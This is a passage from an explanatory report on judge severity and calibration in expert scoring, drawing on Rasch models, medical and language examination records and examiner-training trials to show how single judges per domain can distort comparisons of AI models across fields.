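Judge 1 scored the two responses shared with Judge 2 an average of 1.5 points higher than Judge 2 did, and Judge 2 scored the two shared with Judge 3 an average of 1.5 points higher than Judge 3 did. The biases are therefore 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Judges 1 and 3 share no responses, but comparing each with Judge 2 gives a difference of 3 points between them. Response 1 has a higher raw score than Response 6 (8 against 6), but after calibration Response 6 scores higher (7.5 against 6.5).

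If Judge 2 had not scored Responses 4 and 5, Judge 3 would share no responses with the other judges. Biases of 1.5, 0 and −1.5 would still fit the scores, and Response 6 would still be one point ahead of Response 1. But biases of 0.75, −0.75 and 0, which also sum to zero, would fit exactly as well, and Response 1 would then be ahead, 7.25 to 6.

MacKay and colleagues also measure the strength of the connection with μ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix related to the Laplacian. It is 0 for a disconnected design, 0.18 for the connected example above, and 1 for a complete design, in which several judges all score every response with equal confidence. With a suitable choice of origin, a change to the scores alters the results by at most 1/√μ₂ times the size of the change, with both measured using the confidence weights. This factor is 2.3 for the example and 1 for the complete design.

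In a simulation with 15 judges and 3,000 items on a scale from 0 to 100, plain averages of two scores per item were off by about 10 points on average, and it took more than six judges per item to bring that error down to 6 points. Fisher's method reached that level with two or three judges, and using the judges' confidence reduced the error by about another point. The simulated biases had a standard deviation of 15 points, as large as that of the items' true values, so there was a lot of bias for calibration to correct.

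The results were less clear when the researchers tried the method on data adapted from a university's competition for research grants. Eleven judges had assessed 43 proposals, with two judges for each. The estimated biases ranged from −25 to 18 points, and calibration with confidence replaced five of the ten proposals that plain averaging had ranked highest. But a Bayesian comparison did not clearly favor any method, and only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten. MacKay and colleagues concluded that the competition had needed a better assignment of judges to proposals.

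### The error of a comparison between two domains

The proof shows that an analyst cannot estimate the difference in severity, but the analyst can still describe its likely size. Let σ_J² be the variance of severity among the judges the evaluator might have hired, and let σ² be the variance of a single judge's scores within a domain. The second variance includes real differences between responses, the judge's reactions to particular responses, and random error.

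The average score in a domain equals the model's quality there, minus the judge's severity, plus an error with variance σ²/n, where n is the number of responses. The two domains have different judges and different responses, so their variances add:

variance of the difference = 2σ_J² + 2σ²/n

Suppose that severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and single scores have one of 1 point.

| Responses per domain | 2σ_J² | 2σ²/n | Standard error of the difference |
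|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.71 |

Increasing the number of responses from 100 to 10,000 hardly changes the standard error. In the earlier example, Model A scored 0.7 points lower in law than in medicine on 100 responses each, a gap of about one standard error. A researcher who ignored the judges and treated the scores as independent would report a standard error of 0.14 and conclude that the gap was five standard errors.

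Using more judges reduces the error. If four judges in each domain scored 25 responses each, the severity term would fall to 2 × 0.25/4, or 0.125, and the standard error to 0.38, without increasing the number of scores.

The formula assumes that physicians and lawyers are equally strict on average. If lawyers as a profession mark harder, the gap also contains that difference, and hiring more lawyers will not remove it. The evaluator also needs a value for σ_J from another source, because one judge per domain cannot show how much judges vary.

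### Standardizing scores and adding constraints

Evaluators who compare the raw averages anyway are assuming that a given score means the same level of performance whoever gave it. *Judging Plans and Facets* calls raw scores a "Procrustean solution" for this reason. The UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise had a separate panel for each field, and MacKay and colleagues cite evidence that the panels had different standards. Its organizers said that comparisons between panels were not justified, but some universities still used them to help decide how much to give each department.

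A common remedy is to shift each judge's scores so that all judges have the same mean. MacKay and colleagues object that one judge may have received better work than another. When each judge scores a separate domain, the shift assumes that average quality is the same in every domain, but whether it is the same is what the evaluator wanted to find out.

In the physician and lawyer example, the physician's average for the two models is 4.1 and the lawyer's is 3.2. Moving both to 3.65 gives these scores:

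| | Medicine, raw | Law, raw | Medicine, shifted | Law, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.95 |
| Model B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.55 | 3.35 |

Model A was 0.7 points worse in law and is now 0.2 points better. Model B is still worse in law, but by 0.2 points instead of 1.1. The two differences between domains now average zero, as they would whatever scores the experts had given. Dividing each judge's scores by their standard deviation, as full standardization does, also assumes that quality varies equally in both domains. Standardization is reasonable when the evaluator randomly assigns responses from one pool to the judges, because the judges' averages should then differ only because of severity and chance.

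Facets returns estimates for disconnected data, but according to Winsteps they are one of infinitely many equally likely solutions. Estimates within a subset are still comparable with each other. The program lists the subsets it finds, and analysts should check that list because the standard errors and fit statistics look the same as they would for connected data.

The analyst has to add a constraint to get a single answer. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection* gives an example where two judges scored three people and two other judges scored four other people. The ratings averaged about 5.0 in the first group and 4.5 in the second. The analyst can assume that the two pairs of judges were equally severe on average and conclude that the people in the first group were better, or assume that the two groups of people were equally able and conclude that the first pair of judges was more lenient.

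The manual calls this technique group anchoring. It attributes the whole difference between groups to whichever factor the analyst has left free. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* illustrates this with candidates who each answer one of seven essay prompts. Assigning candidates to prompts at random would justify assuming that the groups are equal. If candidates choose their own prompts, the abler ones may choose the harder prompts, and the analyst needs information from outside the data. Medical and legal responses are closer to the second case, since nobody assigns questions to medicine or law at random.

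*Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested group anchoring in simulations and on 13 judges' ratings of 75 musical performances by high-school students. The estimates of students' ability correlated with those from complete data about as strongly as they did with partially connected designs. The estimates of the judges' severity were less stable. These results are somewhat reassuring for schools that want to rank students from similar groups, but group anchoring does not help compare domains, because it sets the domain averages equal in advance.

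Another Winsteps suggestion is to fill gaps with invented observations that have a very small weight, such as 0.01. In disconnected data, the invented scores alone determine the difference between the subsets, however small their weight, because no real score provides information about it.

### Comparisons that remain valid

The free constant disappears when the same judge has scored both models. Let θ_A and θ_B be the qualities of the two models' legal responses. Subtracting the log-odds for Model B from those for Model A, on the same criterion and the same step of the scale, gives

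(θ_A − β − α_L − τ_k) − (θ_B − β − α_L − τ_k) = θ_A − θ_B

The lawyer's severity cancels out, and adding c to both qualities does not change the result, so the scores identify this within-judge contrast. In the example, Model A leads Model B by 0.2 points in medicine and 0.6 in law, and the shift to equal means did not change either lead.

The difference between the two contrasts is also unaffected by either judge's severity. An evaluator can therefore test whether Model A's lead is larger in law than in medicine, even though the scores do not show which domain Model A is better at. With 100 independent scores per model in each domain and a standard deviation of 1 point, each contrast has a standard error of 0.14, and the difference between contrasts has a standard error of 0.20. These standard errors shrink as the number of responses grows. Model A's lead is more than four standard errors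 in law and 1.4 in medicine, and the difference between the leads is 2 of its own standard errors.

The comparison across domains should be in logits, because a point near the top of the scale represents more logits than a point in the middle. With the thresholds from the previous section's worked example, and if we treat each average as an expected score, Model A leads by about 0.30 logits in medicine and 0.66 in law. Its lead in law is therefore about twice its lead in medicine, although it looked three times as large in points.

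Even in logits, the comparison depends on the two judges spreading their scores in the same way. In Uto and Ueno's generalized model, a consistency multiplier a_j applies to the whole expression θ − β − α − τ. Halving the lawyer's multiplier and doubling every other term in the legal domain leaves the predictions unchanged. With one judge per domain, we therefore cannot tell whether a large contrast comes from a large difference in quality or from a judge who reacts strongly to small differences, so the direction of the contrast is more reliable than its size.

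A contrast also keeps any bias the judge has for or against one of the models, so part of the 0.6 points could come from the lawyer's dislike of Model B's style.

*Too Late to Prune* (2026) studied how teams use generative AI in creative decisions. Four raters scored all 148 submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because the raters differed so much in severity. But each rater had scored every submission, so additive differences in severity canceled when the researchers compared the teams. All four raters scored early-search submissions higher than later-selection submissions, though the gap ranged from 0.24 to 0.72 standard deviations. One rater also gave similar scores to teams with and without AI. An evaluation with only one of these raters would still have found an advantage for early search, but its estimated size would have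 depended heavily on which rater it was.

### How much overlap judges need

To compare levels across domains, the evaluator needs a link between the judges, such as responses that both can score. If the link is very small, adjusting for severity can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose that two judges share m responses and that each score has noise variance σ_ε² after removing quality and severity. The estimated difference in severity then has error variance 2σ_ε²/m. Without adjustment, the error is the severity difference itself, which has variance 2σ_J², where σ_J² is the variance of severity across judges. Adjustment therefore helps on average only if m is larger than σ_ε²/σ_J².

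If the standard deviation is 0.8 points for noise and 0.5 for severity, the ratio of their variances is 2.6. Adjusting for severity using one or two shared responses would make the comparison worse on average, and using three would improve it slightly. With 20, the standard error due to severity would fall from 0.71 to 0.25 points.

A connected design guarantees a unique estimate of the difference in severity between two raters, but the estimate can be imprecise because errors add up along the chain that links them. In the ring of 99 music raters, two people on opposite sides are about 50 links apart. If each person had given one score per sample, the standard error of the difference in their severity would have been about five times the noise in a single score. The actual error would be smaller because the raters scored several items per sample.

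Jochmans and Weidner found a serious case of this in data on elementary school teachers in North Carolina, where few students link one teacher to another. In a simple model of these data, conventional standard errors for the teachers' effects were about 40% too small on average, and the estimated effects varied more than the true ones. An analyst who took similar estimates for judges at face value would overestimate both how much the judges differ in severity and how precise the estimates are. Weak links can also create a false pattern. *Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) found that better students seemed to have worse teachers in similar data, and attributed this largely to weak links. Weak links between judges could likewise make it look as if the severe judges had received the best responses.

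Researchers in educational testing have used simulations to test how much overlap is enough. According to *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, some guidance accepts as little as 7% linking data, but there is little evidence behind it. In Wind and Jones's *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, estimates based on three, six or eight linking performances per examiner correlated at 0.99 to 1.0. But in another study, Wind and colleagues found that estimates became steadily less consistent as the number of links fell. A high correlation can also hide an error that shifts a whole domain, because if a poor link moves all the legal responses up by half a point, their order within law does not change.

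Uto (2020) used a stricter standard in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*. The simulations linked two examinations with different candidates but some shared judges and tasks. Uto counted a link as accurate if the error was about as low as it would have been if both groups of candidates had come from the same population, in which case no link is needed.

| Simulated examination | Judges and tasks in common (total) |
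|---|---|
| 100 candidates, 10 judges, all score everything | about 3 |
| The same, but two judges per piece of work | about 6 |
| 1,000 candidates, 20 judges, four per piece of work | about 10 |
| 1,000 candidates, 20 judges, two per piece of work | about 12 |

Linacre had earlier recommended at least five common judges and five common tasks. Uto found that small examinations needed fewer than ten common judges and tasks combined, but the largest and sparsest one needed more than ten. If about half of the common judges and tasks changed slightly between the examinations, one or two more were necessary. Expert-graded AI evaluations are usually closer in size to the small examinations, but an evaluation with one judge per domain has no common judges.

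How the evaluator arranges the overlap also matters. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends that all judges score the same linking set of responses if most responses get only one score. Myford (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, tried this with recordings from a test of spoken English. Sets drawn from six benchmark recordings were enough to put all the judges on one scale. The links were most stable with recordings of strong speakers and least stable with recordings of weak speakers.

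Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, recommend a large linkage set that covers the full range of scores. They also found that scores from automated scoring engines did not connect human judges adequately. An evaluator should therefore be cautious about using an LLM judge as the only link between a physician and a lawyer. People who can link the judges are harder to find across professions than in essay scoring, because few lawyers are competent to score medical advice.

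## What examination records show about strict and lenient markers

An evaluator with one judge per domain needs an outside estimate of how much judges differ, and examinations are the best source. Researchers have compared examiners' marks for more than a century, and some examination boards keep records on hundreds or thousands of examiners.

### The first studies

In *The Element of Chance in Competitive Examinations* (1890), Edgeworth reported that 28 examiners gave the same piece of Latin prose marks ranging from 45 to 100 out of 100. He estimated that only a third to two-thirds of the successful candidates in public examinations would also have succeeded with a different set of equally competent examiners.

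Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two English papers to American high schools for *Reliability of the Grading of High-School Work in English* (1912). The 142 teachers who marked them gave one paper marks from 64 to 98 and the other from 50 to 97. Marks also varied widely, from 28 to 95, when Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise with a paper in geometry, which might seem less subjective than English.

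One or two papers per teacher are too few to show whether the teacher who gave a 50 was strict with everyone, disliked that paper or was having a bad day. Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton collected far more marks from each reader for *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961). Their 53 readers, who included academics, editors, lawyers and business executives, each graded 300 student essays on a nine-point scale without a rubric. About a third of the essays received every grade from 1 to 9, and none received fewer than five different grades. Much of the disagreement was pattern noise rather than severity, because different groups of readers valued different qualities, such as ideas or correct grammar.

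### Physicians who examine physicians

In 1913 the physician William Osler described a harsh, "metallic" type of examiner and a soft, "molluscoid" one. Medical educators now call them hawks and doves. A 1974 paper on the clinical examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians identified one hawk from the records. "Examiner X" had seen 367 candidates, of whom 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of other candidates.

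In *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (2006), McManus, Thompson and Mollon measured the severity of every judge in PACES, the redesigned version of that examination. PACES candidates rotated through five stations and were marked on seven tasks, such as examining a patient's heart or taking a medical history. Two judges watched each encounter and, without conferring, each marked it from 1 (clear fail) to 4 (clear pass). A candidate received 14 marks from ten judges and needed 41 out of 56 to pass. Because both judges in a pair saw the same patient and heard the same words, a steady difference between their marks must have come from the judges.

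The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to 142,030 marks that 1,259 judges had given to 10,145 candidates between 2001 and 2004.

| | Standard deviation (logits) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 0.87 | 87% |
| Judges | 0.33 | 12% |
| Tasks | 0.10 | 1% |

Severity was roughly normally distributed, so strict and lenient judges are the ends of a continuous range, not two kinds of people. The shares cover only the variance the model attributes to candidates, judges and tasks. They leave out random error and judges' reactions to particular candidates, which the model did not estimate.

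The judges' backgrounds explained very little of their severity. Those who had examined more candidates were slightly stricter (a correlation of 0.08), but McManus and colleagues could not tell whether experience makes judges stricter or strict judges choose to examine more often. Judges of non-European origin were stricter than judges of European origin by about 0.09 logits on average. Sex and age made no significant difference.

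Other medical schools have found equally weak patterns. According to *Examiner seniority and experience are associated with bias when scoring communication*, seniority and experience slightly affected Australian judges' marks for communication but not their marks for physical examination. *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated with success*, a study at Paris-Saclay medical school, linked differences between judges to individual behavior and not to status, position or specialty. An evaluator therefore can't predict from an expert's résumé whether they will be strict.

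Past marks are a better guide to a judge's severity when there are enough of them. McManus and colleagues estimated severity separately for the first four sittings and the last five. The two estimates correlated at 0.60 among the 157 judges who had seen at least 200 candidates, but at only 0.13 among the 47 who had seen the fewest. Measurement error probably explains most of this gap. The standard error of a judge's estimated severity was about 0.19 logits after 50 candidates and about 0.07 after 400. After 50 candidates, a judge who is one standard deviation (0.33 logits) stricter than average is therefore less than two standard errors from the average. Many experts in AI evaluations score no more than 50 responses.

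Severity may also drift during a session. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on clinical examinations in which students move between stations. Judges gave borderline students lower marks after watching good performances than after watching poor ones. In one study, the first student of the day at a station scored about 3% higher than the last.

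### How many results would change

Adjusting the PACES marks for severity and task difficulty would have changed 419 of the 10,145 results, turning 263 fails (2.6% of all results) into passes and 156 passes (1.5%) into fails. The pass rate would have risen from 46.6% to 47.6%, and raw and adjusted marks correlated at 0.991.

The effect is small because each candidate faced ten judges, whose severities partly canceled out. If we treat the judges as a random draw and account for four of them giving two marks each, the average severity that a candidate faced had a standard deviation of about 0.11 logits, or roughly one mark out of 56. With a single judge for all seven tasks, the standard deviation would have been the full 0.33 logits, or about three marks.

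McManus and colleagues preferred to pair strict judges with lenient ones, so that the raw marks could be used without adjustment, rather than tell strict judges to soften their marking. A fixed bias can be corrected statistically, but a judge who is trying to change becomes harder to predict. They also warned against the common proposal to save money by using one judge per station, because it would have made their own analysis impossible and severity might have grown unnoticed.

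### Why judges matter more in some examinations

Judges had a far greater influence on scores in another clinical examination. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* (Faherty, Counihan and colleagues, 2020) compares the 12% for PACES with the results of a 2008 study by Harasym and colleagues of medical students' communication skills, in which differences in judges' severity made up 44% of the variance and differences between students only 10%. The students went through six stations, where judges rated them on 28 criteria. Adjusting for severity changed the pass or fail result of about 11% of the students.

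A third examination, PLAB 2, falls between these two. It is a clinical test for physicians who trained abroad and want to work in Britain's National Health Service. It has 18 stations with one judge at each, and station scores run from 0 to 12. In *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, Homer (2022) analyzed 313,593 station scores that 862 judges gave to 17,604 candidates. Judges accounted for 15.9% of the variance in these scores and candidates for 11.4%, while 66.5% was unexplained.

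Homer's 15.9% and the 12% for PACES are not directly comparable, because Homer's total includes the unexplained variance and the totals for the other two examinations do not. Leaving it out of the PLAB 2 figures as well gives a fairer comparison. The last column avoids the problem by dividing the variance between judges by the variance between candidates.

| Examination | Judges' share | Candidates' share | Judge variance / candidate variance |
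|---|---|---|---|
| PACES | 12% | 87% | 0.14 |
| PLAB 2 | 47% | 34% | 1.4 |
| Communication skills | 44% | 10% | 4.3 |

The differences arise partly from how much the candidates vary in ability. Students who have just finished the same course probably differ less than the physicians who took PACES, more than half of whom failed. The variance between candidates was 0.20 in the communication examination and 0.76 in PACES. If PACES candidates had varied as little as those students, the judges' share would have risen from 12% to about 34% without any judge becoming stricter or more lenient. The same effect should appear when evaluators compare leading AI models of similar quality.

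But the judges' severity also varied more in the communication examination, with a variance of 0.86, about eight times the figure for PACES. Logits from different examinations are not strictly comparable, so the exact multiple means little. Still, judging communication may leave more room for personal standards than judging a physical examination does. PACES judges also work in pairs, and McManus and colleagues suggest that a colleague's presence may make each judge more careful.

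The number of judges per candidate has a large effect on the final result, although it does not change the judges' share of the variance in a single mark. At one PLAB 2 station, the variance due to the judge (0.96) is greater than the variance due to the candidate (0.69). Averaging over 18 stations with different judges reduces the variance due to judges to 0.05, about 8% of the variance between candidates. If an AI model has only one judge per domain, its score in law is not averaged over judges, so it is like a PLAB 2 candidate's score at a single station.

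Homer put the reliability of the whole 18-station examination at 0.75 for comparing candidates with one another. When he counted differences between judges, stations and sittings as error, it fell to 0.68. Judges accounted for 7.9% of the variance in the single overall grade they gave at each station, about half their share of the variance in the detailed scores. But the grades contained more unexplained variance, and their reliability was lower (0.69).

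Judges' severity can also affect the pass mark. PLAB 2 sets its pass mark from the relation between judges' detailed scores and their overall grades. When Homer removed the estimated effects of judges, stations and sittings, the average pass mark fell from 46.8% to 43.7%, and the share of candidates who passed rose from 87.2% to 97.1%. Homer treats these pass rates as indicative because the real examination has further rules, and he considers adjusted scores hard to justify for actual decisions. An AI developer who sets a release threshold from experts' scores should still check whether the threshold depends on which experts gave them.

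Faherty and colleagues had 12 physicians mark the same three recordings of acted performances. The highest and lowest marks were 30 percentage points apart for the good performance, 24 for the average one and 28 for the weak one. All 12 physicians gave the good performance honors and failed the weak one, but the average performance received four passes, six borderline results and two fails. The intraclass correlation for a single physician was still 0.89, because the recordings differed so much in quality. When the physicians marked in pairs and agreed on a score, the ranges shrank to 24, 12 and 16 points.

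### Essays and language tests

Language testers have used the many-facet Rasch model more than most researchers. In *Examining Rater Errors in the Assessment of Written Composition* (1994), George Engelhard applied it to 264 compositions from an eighth-grade writing test in the state of Georgia. The 15 judges differed significantly in severity. About 80% of their ratings fell in the two middle categories of the scale, a sign of centrality, and two judges showed a halo effect.

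The largest differences in severity come from the TestDaF, the German test for university applicants used in the earlier worked examples. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) analyzed a worldwide sitting with about 1,350 candidates. All the judges were language specialists who had met strict selection criteria and completed training. Eckes later studied the listening section, where candidates answer each question in a few written words, for *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment* (Eckes, 2020). The table also includes the histotechnology examination that Linacre, Wright and Lunz analyzed in 1990.

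| Examination | Judges | Range of severity (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| TestDaF writing | 29 | 4.26 |
| TestDaF speaking | 31 | 2.85 |
| Histotechnology | 15 | 0.86 |
| TestDaF listening | 10 | 0.28 |

A range depends on the two most extreme judges and tends to widen as a panel grows, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Even so, the ranges for listening and essay judges within the TestDaF differ strikingly. Listening judges compare short answers with a list of correct ones and mark them right or wrong, while essay judges decide how well a candidate has handled a task. A meta-analysis of 79 studies by Hoyt and Kerns, which Eckes cites, found a similar pattern. On average, 37% of the variance in ratings came from judges' overall severity and their reactions to particular people, and the figure rose to 49% for qualities that judges had to infer. Severity is therefore likely to be a bigger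 problem when experts rate the overall quality of an AI model's advice than when they check whether it mentions a particular drug interaction.

Two judges marked each TestDaF candidate, so differences in severity canceled out less than in PACES. Adjusting for severity would have changed the reported level of 13.5% of candidates in writing and 17.1% in speaking. The share was larger in speaking even though the speaking judges were closer together in logits, which shows that the range of severities is a poor guide to how many decisions depend on the judge. That number also depends on how many candidates are near a boundary between levels and which judges they get.

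Most of the changes would have been downward in writing (140 of 183) and upward in speaking (208 of 231). Fair averages use the average judge as the standard and give every judge equal weight. If stricter judges do more of the marking, most candidates will move up. An evaluator who reports adjusted scores should therefore say which judges' average is the standard.

As in the smaller panel of 18 judges, some judges were stricter on one criterion than on another. For writing, 38% of judge-criterion pairs departed significantly from the model's predictions, compared with 3.6% of judge-candidate pairs. Eckes found no sign that the judges as a group favored men or women. After these results, the TestDaF began to award levels based on fair averages, and its training now puts more weight on each judge's consistency than on making all judges equally strict.

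### Professional marking pools

Companies that mark American school tests report much smaller differences. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a study from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, covers 1,329 judges who marked short written answers on a scale from 0 to 2. The company mixed in answers that experts had already scored, without telling the judges which ones. Across 644,670 of these checks, the judges' scores differed from the experts' by an average of about 0.16 points. Differences between judges accounted for about 3% of the variance in the size of these errors, and differences between answers accounted for 22%. Experience, education and current work as a teacher had no effect on accuracy.

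This study measured the size of each error but not its direction. A judge who was always slightly too strict and one who was always slightly too lenient would look the same, so the 3% is not comparable with the 12% for PACES. However, a judge's average bias in either direction cannot be larger than the average size of that judge's errors, so biases in this pool averaged no more than about 0.16 points, or 8% of the scale's two-point range.

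The finding comes from a company with an interest in showing that its judges are accurate, but the company's procedures make it plausible. The company trains judges on sample answers for each type of question, requires them to match the experts on at least 70% of a qualifying set, and then has supervisors monitor them through the hidden checks. Some medical schools also report small effects. At Paris-Saclay, the variance due to judges was well below the limit that the Association for Medical Education in Europe recommends.

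Few AI evaluations have such a pool. Their experts usually score long, open-ended responses for a few days or weeks, and there may be no agreed scores to check their scoring against.

### Severity in score points

An evaluator who wants to judge a gap between two domains needs σ_J, the standard deviation of rater severity, and the clinical records give a rough value for it. In PLAB 2, it was 0.98 points on the 12-point station score, or about 8% of the scale. In PACES, it was 0.33 logits, which for a middling candidate corresponds to about 0.22 points on the scale from 1 to 4, or about 7%. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same percentages would be about 0.3 points.

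That is lower than the 0.5 points assumed in the earlier calculation for the physician and the lawyer. With 100 responses per domain, the standard error of the difference between domains would fall from 0.72 to about 0.45 points, and Model A's 0.7-point deficit in law would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but still not strong evidence.

A σ_J of 0.3 points may be too low for AI evaluations. PLAB 2 and PACES judges are trained and work to a shared standard for a familiar kind of candidate, whereas experts new to AI evaluation may have very different ideas of what a chatbot should do. The figure also leaves out any difference in strictness between professions.

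### Which judge is right

Examination records measure how judges differ from one another but cannot establish who is correct. Examiner X's low pass rate, for example, does not show whether that strictness was justified. McManus and colleagues mention the suggestion that lenient judges are "candidate centred", wanting as many people as possible to pass, while strict ones are "patient centred", wanting to keep incompetent physicians away from patients.

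Adding an expert's scores helps only if there is good reason to trust the expert. In the TestDaF listening study, Eckes compared nine judges with an expert who had helped write their manual and train them. The judges agreed with the expert on 92.8% of answers, but seven of the nine were significantly stricter. Eckes treated the expert as the standard, which is reasonable when the task is to apply a manual the expert co-wrote, but the scores alone fit equally well with the expert being too lenient. Similarly, if a physician scores a chatbot's medical advice more strictly than colleagues do, the scores cannot show who is right. Deciding that would take other evidence, such as whether patients who followed the advice came to harm.

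## What experiments show about training and calibrating judges

Statistical adjustment can correct for severity only if judges have scored some of the same responses, so many organizations also train judges to apply a common standard before they start scoring. Experiments suggest that training often makes judges more consistent and sometimes makes them stricter as a group, but rarely makes them equally strict.

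### How a calibration session works

The usual method is frame-of-reference training, in which judges see examples of work at several levels and learn what score each deserves. Before the session, a panel of experts agrees on a score for each of a set of benchmark responses and writes a short justification. The judges read the rubric and score the benchmarks independently, then see the panel's scores and reasons and discuss the differences. Some programs end with a qualifying test, in which judges must come close to the agreed scores on further responses before they can begin work.

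The amount of training judges receive varies a great deal. For *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, nine anesthesiologists had a two-day session and then individual coaching, using 24 recordings whose scores a panel had agreed on. They practiced until they matched the panel exactly on one type of rating and came within a point on another. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot responses in the mental health study mentioned earlier had a single 90-minute session.

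### Whether training removes differences in severity

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied eight experienced and eight inexperienced judges of an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. They scored overlapping sets of essays, 60 in all, before and after training. At first the inexperienced judges were stricter and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most judges more consistent, but the judges still differed significantly in severity.

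Eckes cites other language-testing studies with the same result. Lumley and McNamara (1995) and Barrett (2001) found that judges still differed in severity after training, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that the differences lasted for three years. A plausible explanation is that training teaches judges which features matter but leaves each of them to decide how much is enough for a score of 4. Greater consistency is still useful to an evaluator who plans to adjust the scores.

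Some of the improvement may come from practice or from seeing examples. In a study of a speaking test, Davis (2014) found that judges' severity and consistency already met the usual standard for such tests in the first session, before they received training or saw the rubric. But they had received example responses, which Davis considers a possible reason.

Training had a much larger effect in *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, where judges scored trainee physicians' teaching. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training, and judges' severity then accounted for almost none of the variance in scores. Agreement had started near zero, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The judges also rated specific behaviors, such as whether the teacher encouraged further learning, which may be easier to agree on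 than overall quality.

### Trials with clinical examiners

*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found inconsistent results. In a 1980 study, up to two and a half hours of training did not improve agreement among 18 examiners when they scored the same recordings again two months later. In a 2014 study of 21 physicians, a 90-minute workshop made judges stricter but no more accurate. In a 2023 study of 36 physical therapists, two 90-minute online discussions improved accuracy, and the improvement remained a month later, although judges who were accurate at the start did not improve.

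The largest trial in the review is by Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*. They randomly assigned 171 physicians from 12 British medical schools to a calibration group or a control group. In about 35 minutes, the calibration group scored an excellent and a borderline recording of students advising a patient with asthma, saw the panel's score and reasons after each one, and discussed them for 10 minutes. They then scored two new recordings, one good and one borderline, on a scale from 6 to 27. The control group scored the new recordings before going through the calibration material.

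| | Calibrated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the group's average score | 3.02 points | 2.51 points |
| Judges who failed the borderline student | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| Judges who passed the good student | 88.5% | 94.0% |

Calibration did not bring the judges' scores closer together. The trial was large enough to detect a 30% reduction in the spread, but it could have missed a smaller one. Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant. Calibration brought some judges into line with the panel, which had failed the borderline student, but 63% of the calibrated judges still passed the student. The panel members had also disagreed with each other, and their scores for this recording ranged from 10 to 21.

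Yeates and colleagues also report that calibration brought outlying judges closer to the average on the borderline recording. This result is less secure because they identified outliers from the first recording each judge scored, which for the control group was also one of the two recordings used to measure the outcome. An unusual score on that recording could therefore both make a control judge an outlier and increase the control group's measured spread.

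More training might work better. In an earlier study cited in the trial report, six hours of training over three months moderately reduced differences between judges. But Thampy and colleagues found no consistent relation between the length of training and its effect.

Several studies in the review found that trained judges gave lower marks or failed more candidates. After a three-day program in Tanzania, judges often scored performances meant to be excellent as average. This effect could distort comparisons between domains. If an evaluator trains the lawyer but not the physician, the training may lower the legal scores and make the model look worse at law. Training both does not guarantee a common standard, because a legal panel may set stricter benchmarks than a medical one.

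### Individual feedback

An evaluator can also tell each judge how strict or inconsistent their past scores were. Language testers have tried this with mixed results, and the evidence from clinical examinations is thin. In one program that Thampy and colleagues describe, trainers watched examiners and gave them structured feedback. The examiners reported learning more than a comparison group, but the researchers did not test whether the examiners' scoring improved. In another, 200 examiners could compare their scores with those of previous users. They became more confident, but nobody measured their accuracy.

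Feedback on severity is also hard to act on, as McManus and colleagues warned. A judge who learns that their scores are half a point below average may overcorrect or raise only the scores of weak responses.

### Drift and the order of responses

Severity can change while a judge works. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, measured this with recordings that examiners scored between live students during a medical school examination. On a scale from 6 to 27, the average score was 19.9 from examiners who saw a given recording early in the session and 18.6 from those who saw it late. Because the performances were identical, the difference must have come from a change in the examiners.

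The finding is tentative because the researchers found no significant trend across all the scores from the examination. Marks rose by 0.88% per station in one previous study but fell slightly over the day in another, mentioned above. Neither study could rule out changes in the students as the cause.

A drop of 1.3 points is about 6% of that scale, or 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the earlier example, the physician's scores put Model A 0.2 points ahead of Model B in medicine. If the physician had scored all of Model A's responses before Model B's, drift of this size could have produced the whole lead. Comparing two models' scores from the same judge removes the effect of the judge's severity only if that severity stays constant. Shuffling the responses spreads the drift over both models.

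Another problem is the contrast effect, in which work looks worse after strong work and better after weak work. Yeates and colleagues summarize three earlier experiments in which the effect was moderate, at about 0.6 standard deviations. It accounted for 24% of the variance in scores, compared with 18% for judges' severity. The 2022 study, however, found no contrast effect. Recordings averaged 19.5 after stronger students and 18.9 after weaker ones, which is the opposite of what a contrast effect would produce, and the difference was not significant. The preceding students may not have differed enough from the recorded ones, since they were only three or four points above or below the recording on average.

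*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports evidence of assimilation, in which a score moves toward the quality of the preceding work. If Model A is stronger and its answer to each question always comes just before Model B's, assimilation would raise Model B's scores and shrink the difference between the models, while a contrast effect would lower Model B's scores and exaggerate the difference. An evaluator can't know in advance which effect will occur, which is another reason to shuffle the responses.

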